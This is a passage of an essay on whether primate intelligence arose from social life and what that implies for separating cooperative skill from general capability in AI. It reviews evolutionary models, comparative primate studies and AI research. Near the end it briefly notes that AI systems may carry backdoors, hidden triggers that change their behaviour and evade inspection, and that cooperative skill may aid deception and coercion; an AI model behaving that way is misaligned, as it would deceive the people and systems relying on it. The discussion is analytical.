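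Reading other minds might make cooperation easier still. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that infers what its partners are like and cooperates with those it judges to be like itself. In their evolutionary simulations, this agent caused cooperation to emerge. This suggests that reading minds would be useful to a cooperator, but the researchers built the ability into the agent, so the simulations don't explain how it evolved.

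### Cooperation creates an opening for cheats

McNally and Jackson studied hidden cheating with a simpler model, in which only the proportions of three fixed strategies change. Conditional cooperators try to help only other cooperators. Honest defectors never help. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they conceal this and lose d by doing so. When one individual helps another, the helper loses c and the partner gains b. Cooperators help an honest defector by mistake in a fraction s of encounters. They fail to see through a deceiver with probability q, so they help a deceiver in a fraction q + s − qs of encounters.

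Among cooperators, a rare deceiver does better than they do if:

b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c

With b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, cooperators earn 1 point per encounter. If deception works 80% of the time, a deceiver earns 1.26 − d, where d is the points lost to hiding, and will spread if d is less than 0.26. If deception works only half the time, the deceiver earns 0.9 − d and can't spread even if d is zero.

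Once deceivers who spread this way have replaced the cooperators, they have nobody left to fool. Honest defectors then do better because they spend no effort on hiding their defection, and both cooperation and deception disappear. Deceivers last only if cooperators get better at spotting them as deception becomes more common. McNally and Jackson assumed that q, the probability that a deception succeeds, equals the proportion of the population that is not deceptive, so deceivers nearly always succeed when they are rare and nearly always fail when almost everyone is deceptive. Cooperators and deceivers can then coexist, provided that deception takes little enough effort and cooperators remain common enough to be worth fooling.

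The assumption is reasonable for animals that learn from experience, but it determines the model's result. The model also doesn't include a brain, so it shows selection for deception, not for intelligence. If an animal can deceive its companions with a trick it learned by accident, as the young baboon may have done, selection for deception need not make it much cleverer.

McNally and Jackson compared primate species because they predicted that species with more kinds of cooperation should have more opportunities for deception. They found a link between cooperation and deception in records of free-ranging animals. The link held when they added captive animals, with an estimated effect of 0.72 (standard error 0.23) for each extra form of cooperation, while the estimate for the neocortex ratio dropped to about zero.

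The comparison supports the prediction, but its measures of cooperation and deception partly overlap. One recognised type of deception is tricking a third animal into dealing with a rival, which can happen only in species whose members help each other in fights. Such help counts as cooperation and also gives a species an extra way to be recorded as deceptive. McNally and Jackson also predicted that deception should be more frequent where helpers give up more to cooperate, which would be a better test.

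### A model that favours ecology

In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018), González-Forero and Gardner asked whether these pressures would produce a brain of human size. In their model, the trait that evolves is how a female divides her energy at each age among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Maintaining a kilogram of brain takes about ten times as much energy as maintaining a kilogram of ordinary body tissue, but the brain learns skills that bring in energy.

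In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a female uses her skills on four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, against a single rival, and with a partner against another pair. They tried many mixtures of these challenges and compared the predicted adults with real ones. The best match for *Homo sapiens* was about 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups, and no competition between individuals. With that mixture, the model predicted a brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the observed 1.31.

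The 60, 30 and 10 per cent figures are therefore correct, but they describe the challenges people faced, not how much each kind contributed to human brain size. In the best-fitting scenarios for humans and their relatives, ecological challenges increased brain size, while social ones reduced it. An earlier version of the model with only ecological challenges had produced roughly Neanderthal-sized brains and bodies, both larger than those of modern humans. Adding cooperation and group conflict improves the match largely by reducing both sizes.

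The reason lies in how skill turns into success. In the version that fits humans, an individual with skill x has competence e^(0.6x), and her chance of success is her competence divided by the sum of her competence and the difficulty of the task. Nature has a fixed difficulty of 1.15, while a rival's difficulty is the rival's own competence. When two partners cooperate, the model uses the geometric mean of their skills. The predicted adult skill is 3.92 units. Leaving out help from the mother, the chances of success for an adult with all or half of that skill are:

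| Challenge | Full skill | Half skill |
|---|---|---|
| Alone against nature | 90% | 74% |
| Against nature, with a fully skilled partner | 90% | 82% |
| Against a fully skilled rival | 50% | 24% |

If a solitary forager's skill is halved, and her brain with it, she loses 16 percentage points, but a cooperator loses only 8 because her partner's brain makes up for some of the difference. The cooperator still saves all the energy that the missing half of her brain would have used. If everyone is in this position, selection favours smaller brains. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, describes this as free-loading on the intelligence of others.

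Individuals have the strongest reason to keep up when they compete, since one with half its rival's skill loses three contests out of four. But if both rivals double their skill, each still wins only half the time, so their larger brains bring in no extra food. In some versions of the model, competition between individuals did enlarge brains, as Humphrey expected, but the resulting bodies were smaller than those of real humans. In others, energy became so hard to get that growing a brain was no longer worthwhile, and the simulated females stopped investing in growth and reproduced early. The 0% for individual competition is therefore partly due to the size of human bodies, and doesn't mean that rivalry can never enlarge a brain.

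The result favoring ecology is partly due to how González-Forero and Gardner set up the model. They could not measure several parameters directly, including how effective skills are and how much energy it takes to learn them. Within a plausible range, they chose values that matched human growth well when all challenges were ecological. They then kept those values fixed while they added social challenges, which favored ecology. The three shares that define each mixture were also free to vary to match just two numbers, adult brain size and adult body size, so a close fit is weaker evidence than it seems.

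In *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025), a later account of the model, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles say they know of no data on how early humans divided their time between such challenges. The model suggests that early members of the human genus mostly got food by cooperating, and later ones mostly got it alone, which seems at odds with how much cooperative feeding varies among chimpanzees. It also predicts that Neanderthals reached their full brain size much earlier than the fossils indicate.

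Culture could change what the ecological result means. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, human-sized brains evolved only when extra learning kept bringing substantial benefits. They suggest that this may happen when young people can draw on the accumulated knowledge of others, though they did not model culture and McElreath calls the connection speculative. If they are right, people solve ecological problems with knowledge they get from others, which is close to Humphrey's idea of society as a school.

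### Brain size as a by-product

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, used the same model to follow the evolution of brain size step by step, from about 0.6 kilograms to 1.3. Brain size increased even though selection acted directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility in the model.

Brains grew because the two traits were genetically linked. In simplified form:

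change in brain size ∝ Σ (genetic covariance of brain size with follicle count at each age) × (selection on follicle count at that age)

If the covariance is zero at every age, the brain doesn't evolve. Here it was positive for follicles late in life. A gene that puts more energy into the brain during childhood increases skill, which brings in more energy and can support higher fertility in later adulthood. Changing the mix of challenges, or how quickly the benefits of learning level off, changes this link without changing what selection directly favours.

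Large brains are a by-product in this model, but they are still useful because they let individuals obtain the energy that makes late fertility possible. Selection does not act on them directly because González-Forero assumed that survival is constant and that fertility depends only on follicles. If cleverer individuals also escaped more predators or won more mates, selection would act directly on intelligence. However, the model shows that a brain can more than double in size without any such advantage, so brain growth in the fossil record does not prove that selection acted directly on intelligence.

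### Which assumptions decide the matter

Gavrilets and Vose's model produced a runaway race between rivals, while in González-Forero and Gardner's model such races tended to fail or produce bodies unlike those of humans. The models differ mainly in what rivals compete for. In the first, males compete for mates, and their brains reduce survival by a fixed formula regardless of how much energy the population has. In the second, females compete for the energy to grow their brains, so if none gains an advantage, all are left short of energy. To choose between these models, researchers would need to know how much social success increased the number of offspring early humans had, and whether it did so mainly through mates or food.

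The models of cooperation differ in what happens to a free-loader. McNally's networks could stop cooperating with a bad partner, so they did better if they were worth cooperating with and could recognise others who were. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, nobody can refuse a partner. If the skilled partner in the example above could leave, the half-skilled forager would have to work alone, and her success would fall from 82% to 74%. She would lose as much from having a small brain as a solitary animal does. Partner choice could therefore remove the advantage of free-loading. To push intelligence higher still, cooperation would have to offer able partners something they could not get by themselves.

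Conflict between groups usually made brains smaller in González-Forero and Gardner's model, but it enlarged them when partners' skills added together and extra learning kept bringing benefits. In *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, the ability to work together tends to evolve first through conflict between groups, which can later use it to meet challenges from nature. Competition and cooperation are then parts of the same cause, because a group that cooperates better can beat its neighbours.

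None of these models tests whether intelligence that evolved socially would help with non-social problems. McNally gave the networks no problems outside their game. González-Forero and Gardner assumed that the same skills work on nature, partners and rivals, so in their model a brain that evolved for any of these challenges was automatically general.

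## Would a social origin produce general intelligence or a social specialism?

If social life made primates more intelligent, it could have improved their thinking in general or only their dealings with one another. Humphrey assumed a general improvement when he traced science back to social skill, and González-Forero and Gardner built the same assumption into their model. But selection can improve a single ability without improving the rest. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) gives the example of a species that stores food, which can evolve an exceptional memory for places without becoming cleverer at anything else. Monkeys might likewise become expert judges of allies and remain poor at opening latches.

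There are good reasons to expect specialism. A module solves a recurring problem quickly and reliably, while general reasoning is slower, probably needs more brain tissue, and can produce useless answers. Burkart and colleagues therefore treat general intelligence as an evolutionary puzzle, and they expect it to evolve where animals keep meeting unpredictable problems. Social problems could count as either unpredictable or recurring. No two quarrels are alike, which was Humphrey's point in comparing social life with chess. But some problems come up in every generation, such as judging whether a partner will return a favour, and a separate mechanism could evolve for each.

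### Catching cheats

In the best-known case for a social specialism, Cosmides and Tooby (2015) argue that humans have specialised procedures for reasoning about social exchange, in which each side provides a benefit on condition that it gets one back. They think these procedures evolved to fit the structure of these exchanges.

Their main evidence comes from another of Peter Wason's puzzles, the selection task. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* describes a version with four cards showing A, T, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other. People have to pick the cards they need to turn over to check the rule. The answer is the A and the 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 4 can break it. About 10% of people get this right. A common mistake is to turn over the 4, which can't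 break the rule whatever is on the back.

In another version of the task, the cards stand for four people in a bar: one drinking beer, one drinking cola, one aged 25 and one aged 16. The rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Most people see that they should check the beer drinker's age and what the 16-year-old is drinking, although the logic is the same. *Reason and less* reports that a change of this kind raises the share of correct answers from around 6% to around 80%. Cosmides and Tooby's explanation is that the rule triggers a mechanism for detecting cheats, people who take a benefit without meeting the conditions for it. *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence* (Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby, 2010) argues that specialised strategies greatly increase people's ability to solve the problems their ancestors repeatedly faced.

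If the cheat detector is a separate mechanism, it should work even when the rest of the mind is busy. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* tested this. People with less general cognitive capacity did as well as others on the social version of the task, and a second task that used up attention made no difference. On the non-social version, performance depended on how much capacity people had available.

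The main reply is that the two versions differ in more than whether they are social. With the letters and numbers, people have to find out whether a rule is true. In the bar, they take the rule as given and look for someone breaking it, which directs their attention to the right cards. In 1995 Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued that people choose the cards that seem relevant, given how they understand the rule and the story around it. They wrote versions with nobody to catch, in which an exception to the rule was easy to picture and worth knowing about, and many more people than usual solved them. The jump from 6% to 80% therefore doesn't prove that people have a cheat detector, though they may have one.

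People's ease in spotting cheats also doesn't prove that the skill is inborn. Burkart and colleagues distinguish primary modules, which develop automatically and have fixed content, from secondary modules, which an individual builds up through learning until they run by themselves. Reading is plausibly a secondary module in humans, and cheat detection could be one too, since adults have had years of practice at noticing who breaks rules.

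Cosmides and Tooby accept that people are also intelligent in a broader sense. In another chapter, they propose that humans have adaptations for managing information that is true only for a while or in some circumstances, and for controlling how it interacts with the mind's many modules. If they are right, an ability to catch cheats doesn't explain general intelligence, which needs its own explanation.

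### Primates that do well at everything

If primate minds consisted only of specialisms, we would expect each species to be good at some tasks and bad at others, depending on its way of life. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, looked for this pattern in decades of laboratory tests. They ranked 24 genera on 30 procedures of nine kinds. In one, an animal had to work food off a bent wire. In another, it saw several crossed strings and could pull only one, so it had to work out first which was tied to the food. Their model treated each result as a sum:

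performance = general ability of the genus + its special talent for that kind of task + error

Deaner and colleagues found no significant special talents. A model with general ability alone correctly predicted which of two genera would do better in 194 of 229 comparisons, or about 85%. Great apes did best overall. The 85% is somewhat inflated, because the abilities were estimated from the same comparisons. Adding special talents to the model still gave 194 correct predictions, which is stronger evidence for general ability, since extra terms usually improve a model's fit to the data it was built on.

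However, none of the tasks was social, so these results can't show that social skill belongs to the same general ability. Deaner and colleagues mention some evidence that it might. Chimpanzees, mangabeys and ring-tailed lemurs have all taken versions of a deception test, and their ranking by sophistication of performance matched their ranking by general score. But with only three species, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

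In a 2007 follow-up, the team compared eight measures of brain size. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports that whole-brain size predicted general ability as well as neocortex size did, which fits poorly with theories that give the neocortex a special role. Deaner warned against taking brain size too literally, since elephants and whales have larger brains than people.

In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) used behaviour outside these tests, so they could include social behaviour. They searched more than 4,000 articles from a 75-year period for reports of innovation, social learning, tool use and the extraction of hidden food. They added Byrne and Whiten's records of deception and corrected for how much researchers had studied each species.

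Across 62 species, all five behaviours were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.51 to 0.74. The correlation between deception and tool use was 0.58. A single component accounted for 65% of the variation, compared with the 20% we would expect if the behaviours were unrelated. Species that scored high on this component also tended to do well in the laboratory tests that Deaner's team had pooled. Reader and colleagues inferred that high general intelligence had evolved at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes.

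The pattern was weaker after allowing for shared descent. The component then accounted for 53% of the variation, and its loading for deception fell from 0.74 to 0.55. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in deception that goes with the other behaviours, so that share fell from about 55% to about 30%. Much of the remaining variation could reflect a separate social talent.

The records are also very uneven. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans and capuchins supplied 96% of the cases of tool use in an earlier version of the data. A few exceptional genera like these can alone create a strong correlation. Reader and colleagues got similar results without the great apes, which reduces this concern, but they still included the capuchins. They also removed reports that counted towards two measures at once, except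 where one of the measures was social learning. An ape that learned to use a tool by watching another could therefore raise its species' scores for both tool use and social learning, and the correlation between these two measures was one of the highest, at 0.69.

Even if the general ability is real, it need not have a social origin. Reader and colleagues found that group size accounted for only 4% of the variation in their general scores, which was not significant. They concluded that if social pressures did drive primate intelligence, the resulting abilities extend beyond social life. But Shultz and Dunbar later averaged the same scores by genus, corrected for shared descent, and found that group size accounted for about 31%. As with brain size, the link to group size varies with the researchers and their methods.

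### Can separate modules look like general intelligence?

Some of the published replies to Burkart and colleagues' review rejected its starting point. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a trait, so it can't explain how minds work or how they evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) put their objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

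They may be right. Monkeys could have one module for reading rivals and another for opening fruit, with no shared parts. If both modules grow whenever the brain grows, large-brained species will be better at both tasks, and factor analysis will find a general factor even though the modules are separate. Deaner and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. Reader and colleagues also accept that correlations can neither prove nor disprove modularity. They claim only that their results don't fit the extreme view that each ability evolves independently, and the evidence supports that claim.

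A general factor could also form as an animal grows up. Burkart and colleagues describe a model of human intelligence in which abilities start out separate and then strengthen one another. A child with a good memory learns more words, for example, and knowing more words makes other things easier to remember. By adulthood, people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, even though they didn't start with a single general ability. Larger brains take longer to mature, which may give abilities more time to strengthen one another.

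This dispute may matter less to the social intelligence hypothesis than it seems. If separate modules usually grow together because they share a brain and an energy supply, a social pressure that enlarged the brain could also have made animals better foragers. Supporting the hypothesis requires evidence that improving social ability improves other abilities too. Correlations among living species can't provide this evidence, but breeding experiments could. Researchers could breed animals solely for success with companions, then test whether their descendants also got better at nonsocial tasks such as opening latches.

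### Two kinds of cooperation

Shultz and Dunbar tested more kinds of social behaviour than Reader's team had. They recorded whether each of 11 behaviours was present or absent in 129 species, and averaged the results for 68 genera. The behaviours fell into two groups:

| Component | Behaviours | Share of variation | Link to brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioecological complexity | Innovation, social learning, tool use, extracting hidden food, deception, coalitions, policing of others' fights | 52% | Larger brains |
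| Reproductive cooperation | Cooperative breeding, paternal care, other care of young by helpers, joint defence of a range | 24% | No link to larger brains, and some sign of smaller ones |

The first component is further evidence against a narrow social specialism, because coalitions and deception correlate with tool use and innovation. It isn't independent of Reader and colleagues' evidence, since they had used five of the same behaviours, and Shultz and Dunbar took four of those from Reader's data. But coalitions and policing were new, and they fit the same pattern. Genera that scored highly on this component also tended to live in larger groups.

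The second component, reproductive cooperation, complicates any claim that cooperation made primates intelligent. Shultz and Dunbar write in their discussion that it was not associated with any measure of brain size, but their results show that genera with more reproductive cooperation had significantly smaller brains and a smaller neocortex. Only the link with neocortex ratio fell short of significance. The link with whole-brain size was no longer significant when the analysis included body size. Marmosets and tamarins, typical cooperative breeders, are very small monkeys, so body size may partly explain the result. The safest conclusion is that sharing the care of young does not require a large brain.

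Shultz and Dunbar go further and suggest that keeping up a pair bond requires less thinking than the behaviours in the first group. Their evidence for this is thin. The first component accounted for 13% of the variation in laboratory performance and the second for 12%, but they counted only the first as a correlation because its p-value was 0.04 and the second's was 0.05. Their method also produces uncorrelated components, so it may make the two kinds of behaviour look more separate than they are.

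Even so, it seems a mistake to treat cooperation as one thing. A monkey that joins a coalition must choose among possible allies who may change sides, whereas a marmoset father who carries his infants has a partner who wants much the same as he does. McNally and Jackson's cooperation score added together behaviours from both of Shultz and Dunbar's groups.

Neither component measures cooperative skill, which is the ability to find, reach and keep arrangements that leave all parties better off. A coalition usually leaves its victim worse off, and a devoted father may need very little skill. The number of cooperative acts animals perform depends on their motives and circumstances as well as their ability.

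### Children, apes and lemurs on the same tests

Tests on children allow a more direct comparison of social and physical ability. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The battery has 16 tasks, ten physical and six social, which are described in *The lemur baseline* (Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler, 2020). The physical tasks include tracking a reward under moving cups, comparing quantities, and raking in food with a stick. The social tasks include copying a solution that a person demonstrates, following a person's gaze, and working out which cup a person is trying to reach.

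The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did better on the social tasks, especially at learning from a demonstration. If humans were more intelligent in every way, the children should have done better on both. At this age, then, human intelligence looks like a social specialism. One reservation is that the demonstrator was human, so the children, unlike the apes, were learning from their own species.

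Fichtel and colleagues later gave the battery to three species of lemur and compared them with apes, baboons and macaques. The lemurs did worse on the physical tasks overall. But the seven species did not differ significantly on the social tasks, even though one of them, the gray mouse lemur, forages alone and has a brain of 1.6 cubic centimetres, about 1/230 the size of a chimpanzee's.

Taken at face value, this is nearly the opposite of what the social intelligence hypothesis predicts. But the social tasks may not have measured social ability well. No lemur, baboon or macaque copied the demonstrated solution, perhaps because it required nimble fingers. Macaques and ring-tailed lemurs beat chimpanzees on the theory of mind tasks, mainly because they were better at finding the cup a person was reaching for. They could have done this by linking the hand to the cup, without understanding what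 the person wanted. An animal that chose at random between two cups would also be right half the time. Fichtel and colleagues point out several of these problems. The samples were also small, with only five baboons and at most 16 mouse lemurs.

Fichtel and colleagues see the results as support for separate abilities and against a general one. The tests were too insensitive to settle the question, because a task that all species find equally easy or impossible can't reveal a difference between them. Fichtel and colleagues also cite a study that suggests the opposite. Seven primate species played a simple game against a person, and the researchers assessed how well each species adapted to its opponent. Performance rose with brain size but not with group size, so even skill at reading an opponent seemed to depend on general ability.

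### Learning from others as a route to general ability

Herrmann's result suggests that a social origin could produce both a specialism and general intelligence. Adult humans are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems, yet young children are not. Children may get ahead later because they are so good at learning from other people. A social specialism early in life would then produce general competence by adulthood.

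According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, learning from others increases the benefit of a larger brain. Burkart and colleagues favour a broad version that applies to many animals. A young ape that stays close to skilled adults comes across far more useful techniques than it would discover alone. Suppose it would meet 5 techniques by itself and 50 in company, and that a larger brain would raise the share it masters from 40% to 50%. The larger brain then adds half a technique for a solitary animal and five for a sociable one. If feeding the extra brain tissue cancels out the benefit of two techniques, only the sociable animal gains overall.

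Selection for learning from others can improve other kinds of thinking if both use the same processes. Reader and colleagues note that researchers increasingly accept that social and individual learning share processes. If selection makes apes better at remembering what their mothers did with a stick, they should also be better at remembering what happened when they tried the stick themselves.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello gives cooperation a larger role in the human case. He argues that people are set apart by shared intentionality, the ability to form a goal with someone else and pursue it together, with each knowing that the other is doing so. When a child and an adult build a tower together, for example, the child has to keep track of the joint goal and both jobs. In 2007 Henrike Moll and Tomasello proposed that children develop new ways of thinking through such activities, because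 they learn to see one thing from several points of view. On this account, cooperation passes on knowledge and also changes how a child thinks about everything else.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues put more weight on the knowledge itself. Each generation inherits techniques that no individual could have invented alone, and adds a few more. Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that larger populations innovate faster because more people can combine one another's ideas. Much of what looks like individual intelligence would then belong to the community. A person born with much the same brain but raised without skilled companions would have few of the same abilities.

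Comparisons of species give the broad version some support. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* explains that if culture and brains drive each other's evolution, species that rely more on social learning should have larger brains and longer childhoods. It describes a comparison of up to 184 primate species, in which Street and colleagues found more social learning in species with larger brains, longer lives and larger groups. These correlations don't show which came first.

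Dunbar and Shultz object that living in groups has serious disadvantages for animals, and that the chance to pick up techniques seems too small a benefit to explain why they do it. They add that only a few primates have much technology or culture, yet brain size varies across the whole order. Dunbar and Shultz think Muthukrishna and Henrich make a compelling case that culture explains the scale of human achievements, but point out that the pair's evidence on population size comes from after the invention of farming, long after the human brain reached its present size. While brains were still growing, stone tools stayed the same for very long periods.

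These are good reasons to doubt that culture explains primate brains in general. The first is less damaging than it sounds, because groups could have formed for protection and only later become places to learn. Dunbar and Shultz allow for this when they say that using social information may be a secondary benefit of group life. Another of their objections is weaker. In a study of six female baboons, those that ate best as yearlings lived longest and had the most young. Dunbar and Shultz infer that baboons learn to forage before they are old enough to learn much from the group. But a yearling has spent its whole life beside its mother and could have learned a great deal from her.

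The cultural accounts also differ in how much cooperation they require. An ape can learn to fish for termites by watching a companion that merely tolerates its presence. Teaching requires an adult to spend time helping another individual learn, and a joint goal requires two individuals to agree on what they are doing. If watching others was enough to give primates general intelligence, that intelligence has a social origin but not a cooperative one. In Tomasello's account, cooperation is essential only for the abilities that separate humans from other apes.

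## Does a social origin imply that cooperative skill cannot be separated from general capability in AI?

AI researchers have mostly cited the primate hypotheses as a reason to train AI systems in groups, reasoning that if social life made apes clever, it might do the same for machines. Even if primate intelligence had a social origin, it would take much more to show that nobody can build cooperation and intelligence separately.

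### How AI researchers use the hypotheses

An AI agent becomes only as clever as its environment requires, and researchers have to build each new environment by hand. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, 2019) looks for a way round this. Its example is someone playing the board game Go alone, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, which leaves nothing more to learn. With an opponent placing white stones, the game has occupied people for millennia, because each player's improvement gives the other a new problem to solve. The paper calls a self-generated series of challenges like this an autocurriculum, and Humphrey's theory is one of its examples from evolution. According to the paper, an autocurriculum can also go round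 in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where players can keep changing strategy without improving.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues proposed a field of research on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They wrote that cooperative competence requires "distinct kinds of social intelligence and skills", and that in humans it grew from a narrow ability into an "increasingly general cooperative intelligence". "General" here means that it works on many kinds of cooperation problem, from personal disputes to arms control, not that it also solves problems in physics. They also warned that learning to cooperate "can be hard to disentangle from coercion and competition".

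Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, made the most detailed use of the primate literature in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024). They treated the social brain and Machiavellian intelligence hypotheses as one. They argued that AI systems may use up the data people have produced and will then need to generate their own. Groups of interacting agents could do this through arms races, learning from one another and "Machiavellian selection". They acknowledged that each of these mechanisms had brought only partial success in AI, and proposed combining them.

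Later writers have often taken the social origin for granted. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) states that the parts of intelligence unique to humans emerge in social contexts, both in evolution and in childhood. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make a stronger claim in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*: "Primate intelligence scaled with social group size, not habitat difficulty." The evidence does not support a claim this strong, because diet predicted brain size in several of the large comparisons since 2017 and group size often did not. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *s3*, writing that human brains "are thought to have evolved for life in groups". They describe a method for training teams of language models to organise themselves.

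### Three meanings of "inseparable"

People who call cooperative skill inseparable from general capability could mean any of three things:

| Claim | What it says | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| By-product claim | A generally capable AI system will have cooperative skill | A generally capable system that is poor at cooperating |
| Spillover claim | Nobody can raise a system's cooperative skill without raising its general capability | A method that improves cooperation and leaves other abilities as they were |
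| Dual-use claim | Nobody can raise a system's cooperative skill without making it better at deceiving and coercing | A method that improves cooperation but not deception or coercion |

Cooperative skill and general capability may be separable in only one direction. Every generally capable AI system might be able to cooperate, even though developers could also build a skilled negotiator that is bad at chemistry.

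The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to advance cooperation in AI without advancing other capabilities. The spillover claim, if true, would make that impossible, and the dual-use claim would make the result more dangerous. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds such research, says it wants "differential progress", meaning faster progress on abilities that raise welfare in many settings than on those that also help a system deceive or disempower others.

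In a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe described two paths for AI. It could become very good at cooperating while still fairly weak at materials science, or superhuman at materials science while still an amateur at cooperating. Dafoe prefers the first path because new technology may cause disruption that people need to cooperate to manage. Some safety researchers prefer the second because socially naive machines would be easier for people to manage. If the spillover claim were strictly true, developers could not choose the path Dafoe prefers.

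### Will a capable system be able to cooperate?

The argument from primate origins to the by-product claim goes like this:

1. The general intelligence of primates evolved to meet the demands of social life.
2. An ability consists of whatever the demands that produced it required.
3. So the general intelligence of primates consists partly of social skill, including cooperative skill.
4. General capability in AI is the same kind of thing as general intelligence in primates.
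5. So a generally capable AI system will have cooperative skill.

The first premise remains in dispute, but the second is a bigger problem, because how an ability arose does not settle what it consists of now. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any flew, but studying insulation would not explain how a wing produces lift. Pinker proposes that people think about abstract subjects using faculties that evolved for physical problems and social coordination. If so, people could now use an ability with a social origin for tasks that are not social.

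Humphrey offers the best defence of the second premise, because he thought that a social origin had shaped human thinking, as when people try to bargain with the weather. But he also wrote that the rise of science depended largely on people training themselves not to think in this way. If physicists reason better about particles when they set social thinking aside, social thinking can't be an essential part of that reasoning. His account suggests that social thinking can be separated from other reasoning to some extent, even in humans.

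The fourth premise is doubtful too. Dafoe points out that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI better than humans at most tasks, could take many forms. Its strengths and weaknesses need not match ours.

The by-product claim may still be true for a reason unrelated to primates. Cooperation is useful for so many jobs that a system without cooperative skill would work badly, so developers have a commercial reason to train it. Dafoe accepts this and expects "some cooperative skill developed as a byproduct of almost any development agenda for AI". This is a good argument for expecting some cooperative skill, but it doesn't establish how much.

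Dafoe uses the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the view that cooperative skill will keep growing with general capability until AI systems can solve global coordination problems. He says Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman have argued for it. If they are right, there is little need to work on cooperation separately.

Dafoe's objections concern how well AI systems could understand and trust one another. People share a biology and much of their culture, so they can often guess what a stranger wants. An AI system's goals might be much more unfamiliar. For example, few people would bet a whole company on a coin toss that either doubles its value or destroys it. An agent that valued money in proportion to the amount would take the bet if the chance of winning were above 50%. AI systems may also contain backdoors, hidden triggers that completely change how they behave. Even if two systems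 let each other inspect their internal workings, neither could be sure it had found every trigger.

These objections show that cooperation depends on more than each party's ability. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that better social cognition could help an individual predict others while making that individual harder to predict. If both parties become more capable, each gets better at reading the other but also becomes harder to read, so they may trust each other no more than before.

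### Can cooperation improve on its own?

The spillover claim needs a different argument:

1. Selection for dealing with companions raised the general intelligence of primates.
2. Training an AI system to cooperate resembles that selection.
3. So training an AI system to cooperate will raise its general capability.
4. There is no way to improve its cooperation that avoids this.

The evidence has not settled the first premise, and the truth of the second depends on the kind of training.

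Developers first train a language model to predict human text, and most of its training signal comes from this imitation. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy contrasts this with the pressures on animals, whose brains devote much effort to alliances, bonds and the minds of others. In a 2025 interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy was hesitant to take inspiration from brains because "we're not doing training by evolution."

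Evans and colleagues would answer that the text is a product of human social thinking, so a model that learns from it absorbs social intelligence. A model that learns to imitate contracts, quarrels and apologies will indeed learn something about cooperation, even though it did not evolve among rivals. But it also learns chemistry from the same text. If models that know more chemistry also cooperate better, the reason may be that developers trained them on more text about both subjects, and developers can change that mixture.

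Dafoe observes that the best language model for poetry has often also been the best for email or history, because what a model learns from one subject helps it with others. This is evidence for spillover, though again it has nothing to do with evolution. Dafoe also thinks the spillover could be temporary. A coding model might benefit from history during training, and developers could later remove most of that knowledge to make the model smaller.

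Training by reward is closer to natural selection, since both favour whatever succeeds. The important difference is who shares in the success. Jha and colleagues train teams made up of copies of a single model, and every copy receives the same reward:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × fraction of the token allowance used)

S is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails, and tokens are the pieces of text that the agents generate. A team that succeeds with half its allowance gets 0.875, whichever member found the answer. No member can gain by cheating the others. In this respect the agents are more like the cells of one body than like baboons in a troop, which have reasons to cheat because they compete for food and mates.

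That comparison suggests that closer cooperation need not produce cleverer individuals. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe how a group's members often become simpler as the group comes to act as one unit. Mitochondria, which were once independent organisms, now depend on genes in the cell's nucleus, and the specialised castes of some social insects have small brains. Simple members are easier for the group to control, and a clever one may pursue its own interests. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues see the same trend in social mammals, and small-brained cooperative breeders fit it. But this is only indirect evidence against the spillover claim, since animals whose interests merge may cooperate more without becoming more skilled at it.

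Competition doesn't automatically produce general ability either. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, improved at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, so it always had an opponent of its own strength. This process is close to Humphrey's ratchet, but it produced expertise only in board games. Agents in an arms race develop only the skills that help them compete. They could become generally intelligent if the contest included a wide range of problems, as it may have for human ancestors.

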